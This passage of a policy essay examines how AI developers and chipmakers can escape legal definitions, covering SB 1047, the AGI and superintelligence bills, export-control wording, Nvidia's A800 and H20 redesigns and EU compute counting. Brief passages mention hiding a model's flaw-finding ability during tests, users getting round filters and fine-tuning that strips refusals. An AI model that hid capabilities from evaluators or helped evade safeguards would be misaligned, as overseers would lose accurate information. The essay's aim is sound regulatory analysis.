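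The cost condition also undermined the bill's provision for updates. A state agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection pointed out, only the legislature could have changed the cost figure. Suppose the agency had found that models trained with 10^25 operations were dangerous, and had lowered the threshold to that level. At 2024 prices such a model cost about $10 million to train, so it would not have met the cost criterion, and the lower threshold would have covered no new models. In August the bill's supporters added a similar condition, set at $10 million, for anyone who fine-tuned an existing model. Their *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* presents it as an advantage that no agency could change this figure.

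Some readers of *SB 1047 Is Weakened* thought the post exaggerated. One commenter expected the first hazardous models to be very expensive, so the bill would still cover them and the government would have time to respond before cheaper models caught up. That argument was reasonable in 2024, but it looks weaker now that Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models fell below 10^26 operations. The criterion that Wiener removed, which has no equivalent in SB 53, would probably have covered many of them.

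### Definitions built from dangerous properties

Some proposals combine properties of the system itself. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building artificial general intelligence (AGI), defines AGI as the combination of high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth and adaptability) and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Aguirre thinks the most acute risks come from this combination, and would make the developer of such a system strictly liable, meaning liable for the harm it does even if nobody was at fault. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that the system was weak, narrow or passive. Because the definition requires all three properties, a developer can look for the one that is easiest to drop.

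That property is probably autonomy. A developer could take a very capable general model, require a person to click "approve" before each action, and call the result passive. Aguirre warns that it may be hard to build a very general and capable system that nobody could easily make autonomous. The essay therefore exempts a passive system only if it would remain very limited in its ability to act "even under modest modification". The developer's system would fail this test, because a user could write a short program to click "approve".

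The other two exemptions are easier to exploit. A system is narrow if it has a limited scope of tasks that it is "specifically designed and trained for", which gives weight to the developer's own account of the design. A system is weak if it performs below a human expert at the tasks "for which it is intended". A developer whose model knows as much as a professional virologist could say that the model is intended for writing novels, which it does worse than an expert novelist. The developer would still have to persuade an agency or an accredited auditor, who might well refuse, but the wording should not help the developer's case. Elsewhere in the essay, Aguirre uses a better test of intelligence, based on the tasks that the model performs best.

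That test belongs to a tiered scheme, which reduces the reward for dropping a property. A system that is strong in only one property faces no requirements during training, and its requirements at release depend on its risk and use. If it is strong in two, the developer must register it before training. Before release, the developer must also obtain independent audits and official approval of a safety case, which is a structured argument that the risk is acceptably low. If the system is strong in all three, the national authority must approve a safety plan before training begins, and the safety case must guarantee a limit on the risk. The scheme therefore uses "at least one", "at least two" and "all three" together, with heavier duties at each step, so a developer who drops autonomy from a system that is strong in all three still faces the audits.

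Within the tiers, though, each property counts as either strong or not. A system that falls slightly short on all three belongs to the lowest tier, which has no requirements, even if it is more dangerous than a self-driving car that is strong in autonomy alone. Counting the strong properties also treats all three as equally important. Aguirre concedes in a note that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive.

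Two proposals in Congress show the same choice in defining superintelligence, meaning AI that at least matches people at most mental work. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a bill by Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, requires "all of the characteristics" on a list. The AI must be able to work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed human performance in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. If a ban used this definition, a developer might avoid it by letting the AI design its own improvements but having engineers install them. The bill reduces this risk by including AI that "can easily be modified" to have all the characteristics. A developer would then have to make the missing feature hard to restore, which takes more work than switching it off. The bill's main duties don't rely on this definition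 and apply to developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, joins its criteria with "or". The bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains, and also AI that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A developer therefore could not avoid the ban on such systems just by leaving out self-modification. But the breadth of the first criterion is a problem. People differ so much in ability that, as Aguirre observes, there is no single human level, and on a loose reading the criterion covers models that companies already sell. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. With penalties this severe, a legislature can join criteria with "or" only if each is narrow enough to justify the ban by itself.

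### Exclusions

Many definitions also list exclusions. An exclusion adds one more criterion to an "all of" list, because the rule applies only to a system that meets the other criteria and does not qualify for the exclusion. A developer can then avoid the rule by adding a feature instead of dropping one.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill that the non-profit published in 2026 for state legislatures to adopt, has an exclusion of this kind. To count as a frontier AI model, a model must be able to perform tasks in at least two domains of human cognitive activity, such as language and planning. It must also have capabilities that could cause death, serious injury or major disruption of infrastructure if it operated without meaningful human control. The first criterion depends on what the model can do "whether through initial design or subsequent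 fine-tuning", so a developer can't avoid the definition by training a model for one domain if fine-tuning would give it a second.

The next sentence excludes any model built and used only for "a single, well-defined task" in a restricted setting. This exclusion matters only for models that meet both criteria, meaning they work across domains and could cause serious harm, because all other models are already outside the definition. The drafters may have been thinking of a model like a surgical robot, which could kill a patient but does one job in one place. But a company could also use the wording to exclude a powerful general model that it sells solely for defending a bank's network. The exclusion could apply even if the model could attack other networks just as well, because it depends on what the developer designed and sold the model for.

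One strength of the exclusion is that a developer has to satisfy every part of it, so a model designed for one task but sold for two would not qualify. Joining criteria with "all of" makes an exclusion harder to use, whereas in a definition it lets a developer escape by dropping one criterion. A drafter should be wary of alternative exclusions, because a developer needs to meet only one.

Drafters could fix the wording by also requiring that the model cannot do other tasks competently and cannot easily be made to do so. A surgical robot would still qualify, but the bank's model would not. The European Commission's exception for its transcription model similarly depends on what the model can do.

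The 5 June 2024 text of SB 1047 included an exemption based directly on danger. A developer could exempt a model from most duties by giving reasonable assurance that it did not have, and would not come close to having, a hazardous capability. The developer had to allow for changes that others might make after training, and had to certify the basis for the exemption under penalty of perjury. One way to qualify was to show that the model would be no more capable than another that plainly lacked such capabilities. The exemption's weakness was that it relied on the developer's own judgement, but it could spare harmless models without narrowing the definition, as *SB 1047 Is Weakened* argued. The Assembly committee's amendments removed the exemption later that month.

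### Choosing a remedy

We can compare the remedies using the invented agent. For the table, we again assume that the chances are independent and the costs add up.

| Definition | Cheapest escape, in performance lost | Harmless agents covered |
|---|---|---|
| All three criteria | 2% | 0.6% |
| Works without approval and finds flaws | 5% | 2% |
| Finds flaws and meets at least one other criterion | 7% | 4.4% |
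| At least two of the three | 7% | 9.8% |
| Finds flaws | 30% | 10% |
| Finds flaws, or meets both of the other criteria | 32% | 15.4% |
| Any of the three | 37% | 49.6% |

Removing criteria works surprisingly well. A definition that uses only the ability to find flaws covers about as many harmless agents as "at least two of the three", but developers must give up 30% instead of 7% to escape it. A developer who gives up the 30% also removes the dangerous ability, as the legislature wanted. Memory and long working hours are weak evidence of whether an agent can attack anything, so requiring them mainly gives developers easy ways to escape the definition. This result depends on the figures. If 30% of harmless agents could find flaws, the single criterion would cover three times as many of them.

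A single criterion is also risky if developers can manipulate the measurement. Suppose a developer learns to hide the agent's ability to find flaws during tests, losing only 1% of performance. The developer can then avoid the single-criterion definition by losing 1% of performance, compared with 3% for a definition that covers systems meeting "at least two" criteria and 8% for one that covers systems meeting "any". Alternative criteria help protect against this, especially if they rely on different kinds of evidence. For example, a compute figure from a cloud provider's records and a capability test result are unlikely to be wrong for the same reason.

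A weighted score gives more points to the criteria that matter most. If finding flaws earns two points and each of the other criteria earns one, a threshold of three points produces the third definition in the table, and a threshold of two produces the sixth. The three-point version is as hard to escape as "at least two" but covers less than half as many harmless agents. A score can also count how strong each property is, so that a system just short of the line on everything still gets most of the points. But a legislature would struggle to explain why one property is worth exactly twice another, and a developer who knows the formula can aim for one point below the threshold. Scores are probably better for helping a regulator choose which models to examine than for defining systems in a statute that imposes penalties.

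Tiers are most useful when a rule has both light and heavy duties. The legislature can use a broad "any of" definition for registration, where covering a harmless system does little harm, and add requirements as a system meets more criteria. But tiers don't improve a bad criterion, and each tier adds another threshold for developers to stay under.

The obvious first change to the present state laws is to delete two of the three criteria that they add to the compute threshold, broad data and general design. Only the third, adaptability, concerns what the finished model can do. After the deletion, the company with the code-only assistant could no longer rely on its design documents, and a weather model would still fall outside the definition because it can't adapt to other work. Developers could still avoid the definition by training with less than 10^26 operations. To prevent that, the legislatures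 would need an alternative to the compute figure, such as a better version of the performance criterion that California gave up in 2024.

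## Wording techniques from export control lists, and how AI chips were redesigned around them

After deciding how to combine the criteria, a drafter still has to word each one. Export control officials have practised this for decades, because the companies they regulate can make money by selling something just outside the controls. An export control list describes goods, software and technical knowledge that nobody may send to certain places without a licence. Many of these items are "dual-use", meaning they have both civilian and military uses, as AI does.

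The main international export control list for computers and electronics comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that includes the United States, Russia and nearly all EU members. The group does not make law. Its members agreed the current list in December 2025, and each state may put it into effect on a different date, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Control Lists* page. The EU combines this list with those of groups that cover missiles, nuclear materials, and chemical and biological weapons. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) contains the combined text that applied from November 2025. An update on 20 November 2026 added items and changed some technical limits, according to *Check your material master*, a guide from the trade software company AEB.

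### How a list entry works

A typical entry in the 2025 text is 3A225, where 3 stands for electronics and A for equipment. It covers frequency changers, which control the speed of electric motors, including those in centrifuges that enrich uranium. A frequency changer needs a licence if it has "all of the following characteristics": multiphase output with a power of at least 40 volt-amperes, an operating frequency of at least 600 hertz, and frequency control better than 0.2%. An engineer can measure all of these on a workbench without seeing the manufacturer's plans. The American state laws on AI use the terms "broad data set" and "generality of output" without providing a comparable way to measure them.

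Notes under the entry address arguments a seller might make. For example, a technical note lists other names that companies may use to market the same device, such as inverters, test equipment and variable speed drives, so a seller can't avoid the control by relabeling the device. An AI statute could similarly cover a model whether its developer calls it an assistant, an agent or a programming tool.

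Defined terms in the list appear in double quotation marks if they have one meaning throughout, and in single marks if a note defines them for a particular entry. "Missiles" in double marks are systems that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. In entry 5A101, on remote-control equipment, a 'missile' is a system that can travel more than 300 kilometres with any payload. AI laws could also use a wide definition for light duties and a narrower one for heavy duties, though using two different words would be safer than relying on quotation marks.

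### "Capable of", and the seller's own claims

The missile definitions depend on what a system is "capable of", so a rocket built to study the upper atmosphere can be covered even if its maker never meant it to carry a warhead. The company with the code-only assistant hoped to rely on its product's purpose to avoid a definition that used the words "designed for generality of output". A better clause would cover a model "capable of performing a wide range of tasks, whatever its developer designed or marketed it for".

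That wording doesn't specify the conditions for measuring the capability. For computer chips, the European Commission's list uses the highest speed theoretically possible, which is assumed to be the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. If a chip reaches different scores in different modes, the highest one counts. A manufacturer therefore can't report a lower speed to officials than it advertises to customers.

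The same device would suit AI. A statute could presume that a model has any ability its developer claims for it in advertisements, technical reports or statements to investors, unless the developer proves otherwise. This would cost the regulator almost nothing to enforce. But it would do little about developers who make no such claims, and it might encourage some to publish less, so it can only supplement a proper test.

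### "Specially designed", and what "limited to" adds

A company could try to avoid a control on a machine by selling its parts separately, so many entries also cover the machine's "specially designed" components. The word "specially" excludes ordinary parts, such as the bolts in a nuclear reactor.

The EU list often uses the phrase "specially designed" but does not define it. US regulations have defined it in two steps since 2013. Under the first step, a part counts as specially designed if its development gave it properties peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance, or if it is for use in a controlled item. The second step excludes several groups of parts, such as common fasteners and parts equivalent to those in uncontrolled products already in production. The broad first step makes the rule harder to avoid, and the exclusions keep it from burdening suppliers of harmless parts.

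In AI law, the phrase "specially designed" would suit add-ons. Suppose a developer publishes a harmless model and, separately, a small file of extra weights that enables it to attack power stations. A clause on "software, data or weights specially designed to give a model a covered capability" would cover the file. The phrase would suit the definition of the model itself less well, because it again raises the question of what the developer intended.

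The phrase "specially designed" can also make an exclusion too broad. Entry 5A001.j covers equipment that searches national-scale internet traffic for named people and maps their relationships, but it excludes equipment "specially designed" for a "marketing purpose". A secret police force could use the same features, and the exclusion does not require the equipment to be unsuitable for that use. The list's exclusion for banking encryption is narrower because it covers only operations "specially designed for and limited to" banking or money transactions. An AI law that exempts models built for a single task could use the same words to narrow the exemption.

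### Technology "required" for a controlled level of performance

A company that can't export a machine might instead export the instructions for building it, perhaps presented as advice about some uncontrolled product. To prevent this, the list controls "required" technology, defined as only the portion "peculiarly responsible for achieving or extending the controlled performance levels". That portion stays under control even when it also applies to uncontrolled goods.

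The definition is narrow as well as hard to avoid. A metalworking textbook helps someone build a centrifuge, but it isn't peculiarly responsible for the centrifuge's speed. An AI clause modeled on it might cover "data, training methods and weights peculiarly responsible for a covered capability, including when a developer uses them in another model". The clause could apply to exercises that train models to break into networks, even if their owner sold them for training programming assistants. General training materials would be harder to classify, because a model's skill at attacking software depends heavily on its skill at writing software.

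A drafter should not copy the exceptions that accompany this definition. The list mostly exempts technology and software "in the public domain", meaning that anyone may pass them on without restrictions other than copyright. This exemption protects scientific publishing, but it would also let a company escape the controls by posting a model's weights for anyone to copy and share.

### Features that are switched off

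Encryption is easy to turn off and back on in software. If the list covered only active encryption, a company could export a product with its encryption off and let the customer turn it on after delivery.

Entry 5A002 covers an encryption function that "is usable or can be made usable". It exempts a function that is off and that only "secure" activation can turn on. To count as secure, the manufacturer must provide the activation mechanism and tie it to one unit or one customer, for instance with a licence key based on a serial number. The key is also a controlled item, and the exporter must give officials the technical details on request so that they can check whether the function works without the key.

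Similarly, the main entry for frequency changers does not cover a slowed-down version if the buyer could restore its speed only by returning it to the manufacturer or by using special software or codes. The list has separate entries for that software and those codes.

Under the matching AI clause, a model would count as having a capability if a user could restore it, unless only the developer could unlock it and did so for one identified customer at a time. In that case, unlocking it would count as supplying a covered model. The clause would cover the code-only assistant if its restriction were just a filter in front of a general network.

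AI developers could probably use the exception only rarely. A company that runs a model on its own computers can control access, although users keep finding prompts that get round filters. Once the company has published the weights, anyone with the skill can fine-tune the model, which has often removed refusals at little cost. A drafter should require the developer to prove that the lock works, and should not count an ordinary refusal as a lock.

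### Assemblies that add processors together

Entry 4A003 covers computers above a certain "Adjusted Peak Performance", or APP. To calculate it, the exporter first works out how many additions and multiplications each processor can perform per second on numbers at least 64 bits long. This rate, R, is the number of operations per cycle divided by the length of a cycle. The exporter multiplies each R by a weight, W, and adds the results:

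APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, which work on whole rows of numbers at once, and 0.3 for others. The limit is 70 weighted teraflops (WT), or 70 trillion adjusted operations per second.

Suppose a vector processor performs 1,600 operations per cycle and runs at 2.5 billion cycles per second. Its R is 4 trillion and its APP is 3.6 WT. A computer with 19 of these processors scores 68.4 WT and falls outside the entry, but adding one more raises the score to 72 WT and brings it inside. A company could instead sell two computers with ten processors each, each scoring 36 WT, and a circuit board that joins them. The entry therefore also covers assemblies "specially designed or modified for enhancing performance by aggregation" if the combined machine would exceed the limit, so a board designed to join these two computers would need a licence.

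An AI statute could treat the connecting software in the same way. In the example of three specialised models behind one chat window, a clause could cover "software that combines models to perform a task, if the combination has a covered capability". (Which models belong to one system is a question of its own.)

The formula also has two large gaps. First, exporters must add up processors that share memory, but not processors that communicate through a local network or through connections that software provides, and large AI clusters rely heavily on such networks. Second, a processor that can't handle 64-bit numbers has an R of zero. AI chips do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a very powerful AI chip could have an APP of zero. The measure suited scientific simulations and nuclear weapons design, but AI hardware could escape it without any special effort by chip makers.

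### A controlled part inside an uncontrolled product

A company might also hide a controlled component in something harmless, such as a powerful computer in a medical scanner. The second general note in the EU list says that the controls "should not be defeated by the export of any non-controlled goods" containing controlled components. It applies when the component is the "principal element" of the goods and the buyer could feasibly remove it or use it for something else. Officials weigh quantity, value, technical know-how and other special circumstances to decide whether the component is the principal element.

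For computers, the list uses a numerical threshold instead of this judgement. A computer is the principal element if it accounts for more than 35% of the system's value. In a scanner that sells for €100,000, a €40,000 computer accounts for 40% and is therefore the principal element. If the company adds equipment and normally sells the scanner for €120,000, the computer's share falls to 33%, below the threshold, though it would be just as useful to someone who removed it.

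A price test would work badly for AI, because copying a model costs almost nothing. The note's question about removal and other uses is more useful. If an AI law exempted finished consumer products, it could add that "a product is not exempt if a user can extract a covered model from it or use the model for other purposes". The law would then still cover a toy that gives children access to a full general-purpose model, but exempt one whose model could only tell stories.

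### Range and payload in missile controls

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a separate group with its own list, parts of which the EU has copied. It reserves the "greatest restraint" for Category I, which includes complete rockets and drones that meet both a range threshold of 300 kilometres and a payload threshold of 500 kilograms. Requiring both allows a simple form of feature-dropping, because a rocket can usually fly further if it carries less.

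A rocket advertised as carrying 450 kilograms for 350 kilometres falls below the payload threshold for export control. But if the same rocket could carry 500 kilograms for 310 kilometres, it has the controlled capability. An older copy of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) list, in a South African government document, tells governments to "take account of the ability to trade off range and payload". The contents of the MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) still include the trade-off clause.

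AI models allow similar trade-offs. A small model may fail a hacking test in ten minutes but pass it in ten hours, because it can use more inference compute. A statute could assess capability "at any combination of running time, computing power and number of attempts that a user could reasonably afford". Without the limit on what a user could reasonably afford, the clause would be too wide, since even a weak model may succeed eventually if someone pays for a million attempts. The MTCR phrase "take account of" is also too loose for a statute with penalties. It guides an official deciding on a licence, but a developer needs to know the rule before training a model.

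The MTCR also controls rockets that can travel 300 kilometres but truly cannot carry 500 kilograms. They fall into Category II, where members have more flexibility (Missile Technology Control Regime handbook, 2017). Reducing a rocket's payload capacity therefore loosens the controls on it but does not remove them.

The MTCR treats hidden components more strictly than the EU's general note does. A system that includes a Category I item counts as Category I itself, regardless of value, unless the item "cannot be separated, removed or duplicated". The word "duplicated" would be particularly useful in AI definitions, because someone can copy a model out of a product and leave the product intact.

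### The chip rule of October 2022

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the export control agency in the US Department of Commerce, added entry 3A090 to the US export control list. It was meant to keep the most powerful AI chips out of China, where the military might use them to develop weapons.

The entry covered a chip only if it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and also reached a processing score of 4,800. This link speed seemed relevant because training a large model requires thousands of chips to work together. Nvidia's A100, then a standard AI chip, had a link speed of exactly 600 GB/s.

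The processing score multiplies a chip's speed by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. Chips can often do twice as many operations if the numbers are half as long, so the multiplication prevents a manufacturer from changing the score just by quoting the speed for a different length. The A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Its score is 4,992 either way (312 × 16 or 624 × 8), which is just over the threshold.

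Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its link speed reduced from 600 to 400 GB/s and its processing score unchanged. The entry covered only chips that met both criteria, so the reduction was enough to avoid it. The lower link speed slowed some large training runs but made little or no difference to work that fitted on one chip or a few. Nvidia then did the same with its next and much faster chip, the H100, and sold the result as the H800.

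### The rewrite of October 2023

A year later the Bureau replaced the entry. It said it was closing loopholes, according to *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The new version dropped link speed and kept the processing score, renamed total processing performance (TPP). Any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for export to China whatever its other features, so the rule now covered the A800 and H800.

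A threshold for TPP alone would have let customers avoid the controls by buying many small chips in place of one large one. The Bureau therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres, counting only silicon made with modern, "non-planar" transistors. The controls also covered chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

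The A100 has a TPP of 4,992 and an area of 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or 6.04. If Nvidia had cut the design into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664 and the same density, so all three would have needed licences. Cutting it into four would have avoided the licence requirement, because each chip would have had a TPP of 1,248, below the floor of 1,600. But the customer would have needed four times as many chips, and wiring to connect them.

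This was paragraph (a) of the new entry. Paragraph (b) covered weaker chips, which exporters could sometimes ship after notifying the Bureau. It applied to chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia responded with the H20, which has the same 814 square millimetres of silicon as the H100 but with much of the processing power disabled. It performs 148 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 148 × 16, or 2,368. Its density is 2,368 ÷ 814, or 2.91. The TPP is 1.3% below the 2,400 threshold and the density is 9% below the 3.2 threshold, so no part of the entry covered the H20.

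| Chip | Link speed (GB/s) | TPP | Performance density | October 2022 test | October 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Inside | Inside |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | 6.04 | Outside | Inside |
| H20 | 900 | 2,368 | 2.91 | Outside | Outside |

After the rewrite, Nvidia had to give up much more processing power to avoid the controls. The A800 kept all of the A100's processing power, while the H20 has only 15% of the H100's TPP of about 15,800. The density test also forced Nvidia to use a very large chip to deliver modest power, because a chip just under 2,400 TPP needs about 750 square millimetres of silicon to stay below a density of 3.2.

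But once the Bureau had removed the link-speed criterion, there was no longer any reason to reduce link speed, and the table shows that the H20's is 900 GB/s, more than twice the A800's. Neither version of the entry covered memory speed, the rate at which a chip reads from its memory. The H20's is about 4,000 GB/s, compared with about 3,350 for the standard H100. A language model has to read its weights from memory repeatedly as it writes, so memory speed often limits how quickly it can answer. The H20 was poor for training large models but rather good for running them, which became much more important within a year of its release because of the new reasoning models.

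An AI statute could adapt the density test by keeping one compute threshold for all models and adding a lower one for models that score far higher on tests than their training compute would predict. Such a model is probably either very efficient or distilled from a stronger one, and a regulator would want to see it in either case. The scores would need to be hard to manipulate, and ensuring that is more difficult than measuring a chip.

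The 2023 entry also exempts chips that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres, which spares most graphics cards for video games. This exclusion is well made because it applies only to chips with a TPP below 4,800. Without that limit, manufacturers could easily have used it to exempt chips of any performance, since they control both the design documents and the marketing. Similarly, an AI statute could allow developers to rely on a model's narrow purpose only below some level of compute or capability.

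### The chip rules since 2023

In April 2025 the American government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or link speed. This was faster than rewriting the export rules again. In July the government said it would grant the licences after all.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026, still requires a licence for chips such as Nvidia's H200, whose TPP is about the same as the H100's. But the Bureau now considers applications for China and Macau case by case, instead of presuming that it will refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, and the exporter must meet further conditions. *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy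 for Exports* (2026) notes that the chips must undergo laboratory testing in the United States and would presumably incur a 25% tariff on entry.

Memory speed, which the H20 had exploited, is now a criterion alongside TPP, and a chip must stay under both limits to get the easier treatment. The limits were evidently set to fit existing products. The Bureau of Industry and Security gives AMD's MI325X as an example of a chip that qualifies. It performs about 1,307 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, for a TPP of roughly 20,900, just under the limit of 21,000. A chip's military danger does not change at that number. Such a limit is simple to apply, but every manufacturer can see from it how powerful the next chip for China may be.

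Another part of the rules became uncertain after the Bureau moved it to a different regulation. In November 2023 the Bureau had required licences for advanced chips going to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, even if the companies received them elsewhere. In January 2025 it made that requirement part of the much larger AI Diffusion Rule. In May it announced that it would rescind the larger rule and not enforce it in the meantime, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. Exporters reasonably asked whether the older requirement still applied.

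The Bureau did not answer until June 2026, when it issued guidance meant to settle the confusion that Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) describes. The requirement still applies, and it also covers a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of the listed countries (Holland & Knight, 2026), so a Chinese firm can't avoid it by buying through a subsidiary in Singapore. For a year, though, an exporter who wanted to read the rules narrowly had a reasonable argument that it no longer applied. When a legislature moves an important clause into a new law, it should provide that the old clause takes effect again if the new law ceases to apply.

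### Complexity, delay and a mistake in the arithmetic

The first version of 3A090 had four alternative ways to reach the processing score. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) contains the rewritten version and the Bureau's answers to 43 public comments on the original. One commenter thought that only a small group of specialists could understand the original, and that smaller companies would either break it unknowingly or stop legitimate sales out of caution. The Bureau disagreed that so few people could understand it, but simplified the calculation.

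Other commenters wanted more time before such rules took effect. The Bureau replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. A developer can likewise finish a large training run before an AI law takes effect. A statute can deal with this by covering models that a company still offers after that date, regardless of when it trained them.

The EU added its own control on AI chips in November 2025, in a new series of entries numbered in the 500s. According to the European Commission's regulation, the member states had all committed to controlling items beyond the changes that the international groups made to their lists in 2024. The EU entry uses the American formula for TPP but sets a higher threshold of 6,000.

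An explanatory note then gives two examples of chips that meet the threshold. The first performs 750 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, and 750 × 8 is 6,000, the threshold in the entry. The second performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers, but 300 × 16 is only 4,800, which is the American threshold. The drafters seem to have forgotten to update the second example. The A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so the example suggests that it is covered even though the formula excludes it. A court would probably follow the formula, but exporters shouldn't have to guess. Worked examples help clarify a definition, provided that someone recalculates them whenever the threshold changes.

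### The "intrusion software" entry

The best-known failure in drafting export control lists came from a definition that was too broad. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement wanted to control spyware that European companies were selling to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software that is specially designed to avoid detection by security tools or defeat a device's protections, and that also either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions supplied from outside.

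The export controls on intrusion software covered the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with it, and the technology for developing it. They did not cover the software itself, because victims would then have needed a licence to carry infected phones across a border.

But people who defend computers do many of the same things. Suppose a researcher in France finds a flaw in a phone and writes a short program to prove it. The program defeats the phone's protections and makes the phone run instructions from outside, so it fits the definition of intrusion software. If the researcher then explains to the manufacturer in California how the program works, that explanation is arguably technology for developing intrusion software. Sending it would then require a licence, and the flaw would stay unfixed while the researcher waited for one.

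The American government proposed its own version in 2015, but security researchers and technology companies objected so strongly that it withdrew the proposal and went back to renegotiate the international text. That year, Hewlett-Packard also pulled out of a hacking contest in Japan, which paid researchers to find and report flaws, because of the controls.

The members narrowed the entry in 2017. They changed the wording about operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", which describes what a spyware operator does and fits an ordinary testing tool less easily. They also exempted "vulnerability disclosure" and "cyber incident response" from the control on technology. Under the definition in the European Commission's list, disclosure counts only if the recipients are responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the repair, and the purpose is to resolve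 it. A note preserves the authorities' right to check that an exporter is doing this. Another note exempts software limited to installing updates with the owner's permission.

These exemptions would be difficult to abuse. A spyware company can call its product a research tool, but it can't easily claim that a foreign intelligence service is responsible for repairing the phones it wants to break into. An exemption for "defensive software" would have been much weaker, because attackers and defenders can use the same program.

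A legislature that regulates AI models able to find exploitable flaws will face the same problem, because defenders want those models too. It could keep the models inside the definition, whatever purpose their developers claim, and exempt particular defensive acts from duties that would delay them. A developer whose model finds a flaw in a hospital's software could then report it to the software's maker at once, but would still have to test the model and secure its weights.

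## Counting compute when training is split, models are merged or one model teaches another

The compute used to train an AI model is hard to add up because developers rarely train a model in one go. They pretrain it, fine-tune it, have it practise on problems, train it on data that other models generated and sometimes merge its weights with those of a related model. If a law counts only some of these steps, a developer can move compute into the steps it leaves out.

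### How developers can divide the work

The simplest way to split training is over time. A developer trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, then trains it further with the same amount some months later. Neither stage exceeds 10^26 FLOP, but the finished model has had 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP of training. A developer can also rent computing power from several cloud companies for one training run, so that each company sees only part of it. The total is unchanged, and the EU and state thresholds apply to a model wherever its developer trained it, so a developer who reports only one company's share is giving a false figure.

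Other methods can also reduce the total that a law counts. In merging, a developer trains two or more models separately and combines their weights, such as by averaging them. Distillation lets a new model benefit from the computation used to train an older one. Extra inference compute can also make up for less training. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) also describes model expansion, in which a developer adds new, untrained weights to a trained model and continues training. In the experiments it cites, this took 20% to 76% less compute than training an equally good model from scratch.

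### What the European Commission counts

Article 51 of the EU Act sets its threshold for the "cumulative" amount of computation used in training. In an annex to its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission tells providers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities. It then gives examples. (Synthetic data is data that AI models generate.)

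| Computation | Does it count towards 10^25? |
|---|---|
| Everything that directly updates the model's weights, in any stage of training | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training any weights that the developer merges, averages or uses as a starting point | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
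| Training the parent model used in distillation | No |
| Training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning | No |
| Evaluations and safety tests | No |
| Research that helps only through what people learn from it, and failed experiments with synthetic data | No |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute used to generate all 100 samples counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the best 10. Leaving out the compute used for safety tests is sensible, since otherwise thorough testing could push a model over the threshold.

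The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public data. But the exemption applies regardless of who generated the data, so a developer could generate a large dataset, publish it, and leave the compute used to generate it out of the total. Competitors could then use the data too, which will deter many developers. A narrower exemption would apply only if someone unconnected with the developer had generated the data.

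Providers can't restart the compute count at each stage. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run begins, before or after release, as work on the same model. A provider whose first estimate is below 10^25 must keep tracking the total and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has crossed the threshold or will cross it.

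The European Commission's official page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), dated the guidelines to 18 July 2025 and listed no revision as of May 2026. A law firm's update from July 2026, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates them to both 28 April and 18 July 2026, but these dates are probably mistakes, because the update describes the same 10^23 figure for general-purpose models. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had not committed to updating the 10^25 threshold, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. A developer should still check for a newer text before relying on an exclusion, because the Commission has said that its list may change.

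### Estimating the total

The European Commission describes two ways to estimate training compute. One is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve in practice. The other works from the model's design. For many large language models, a good approximation is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

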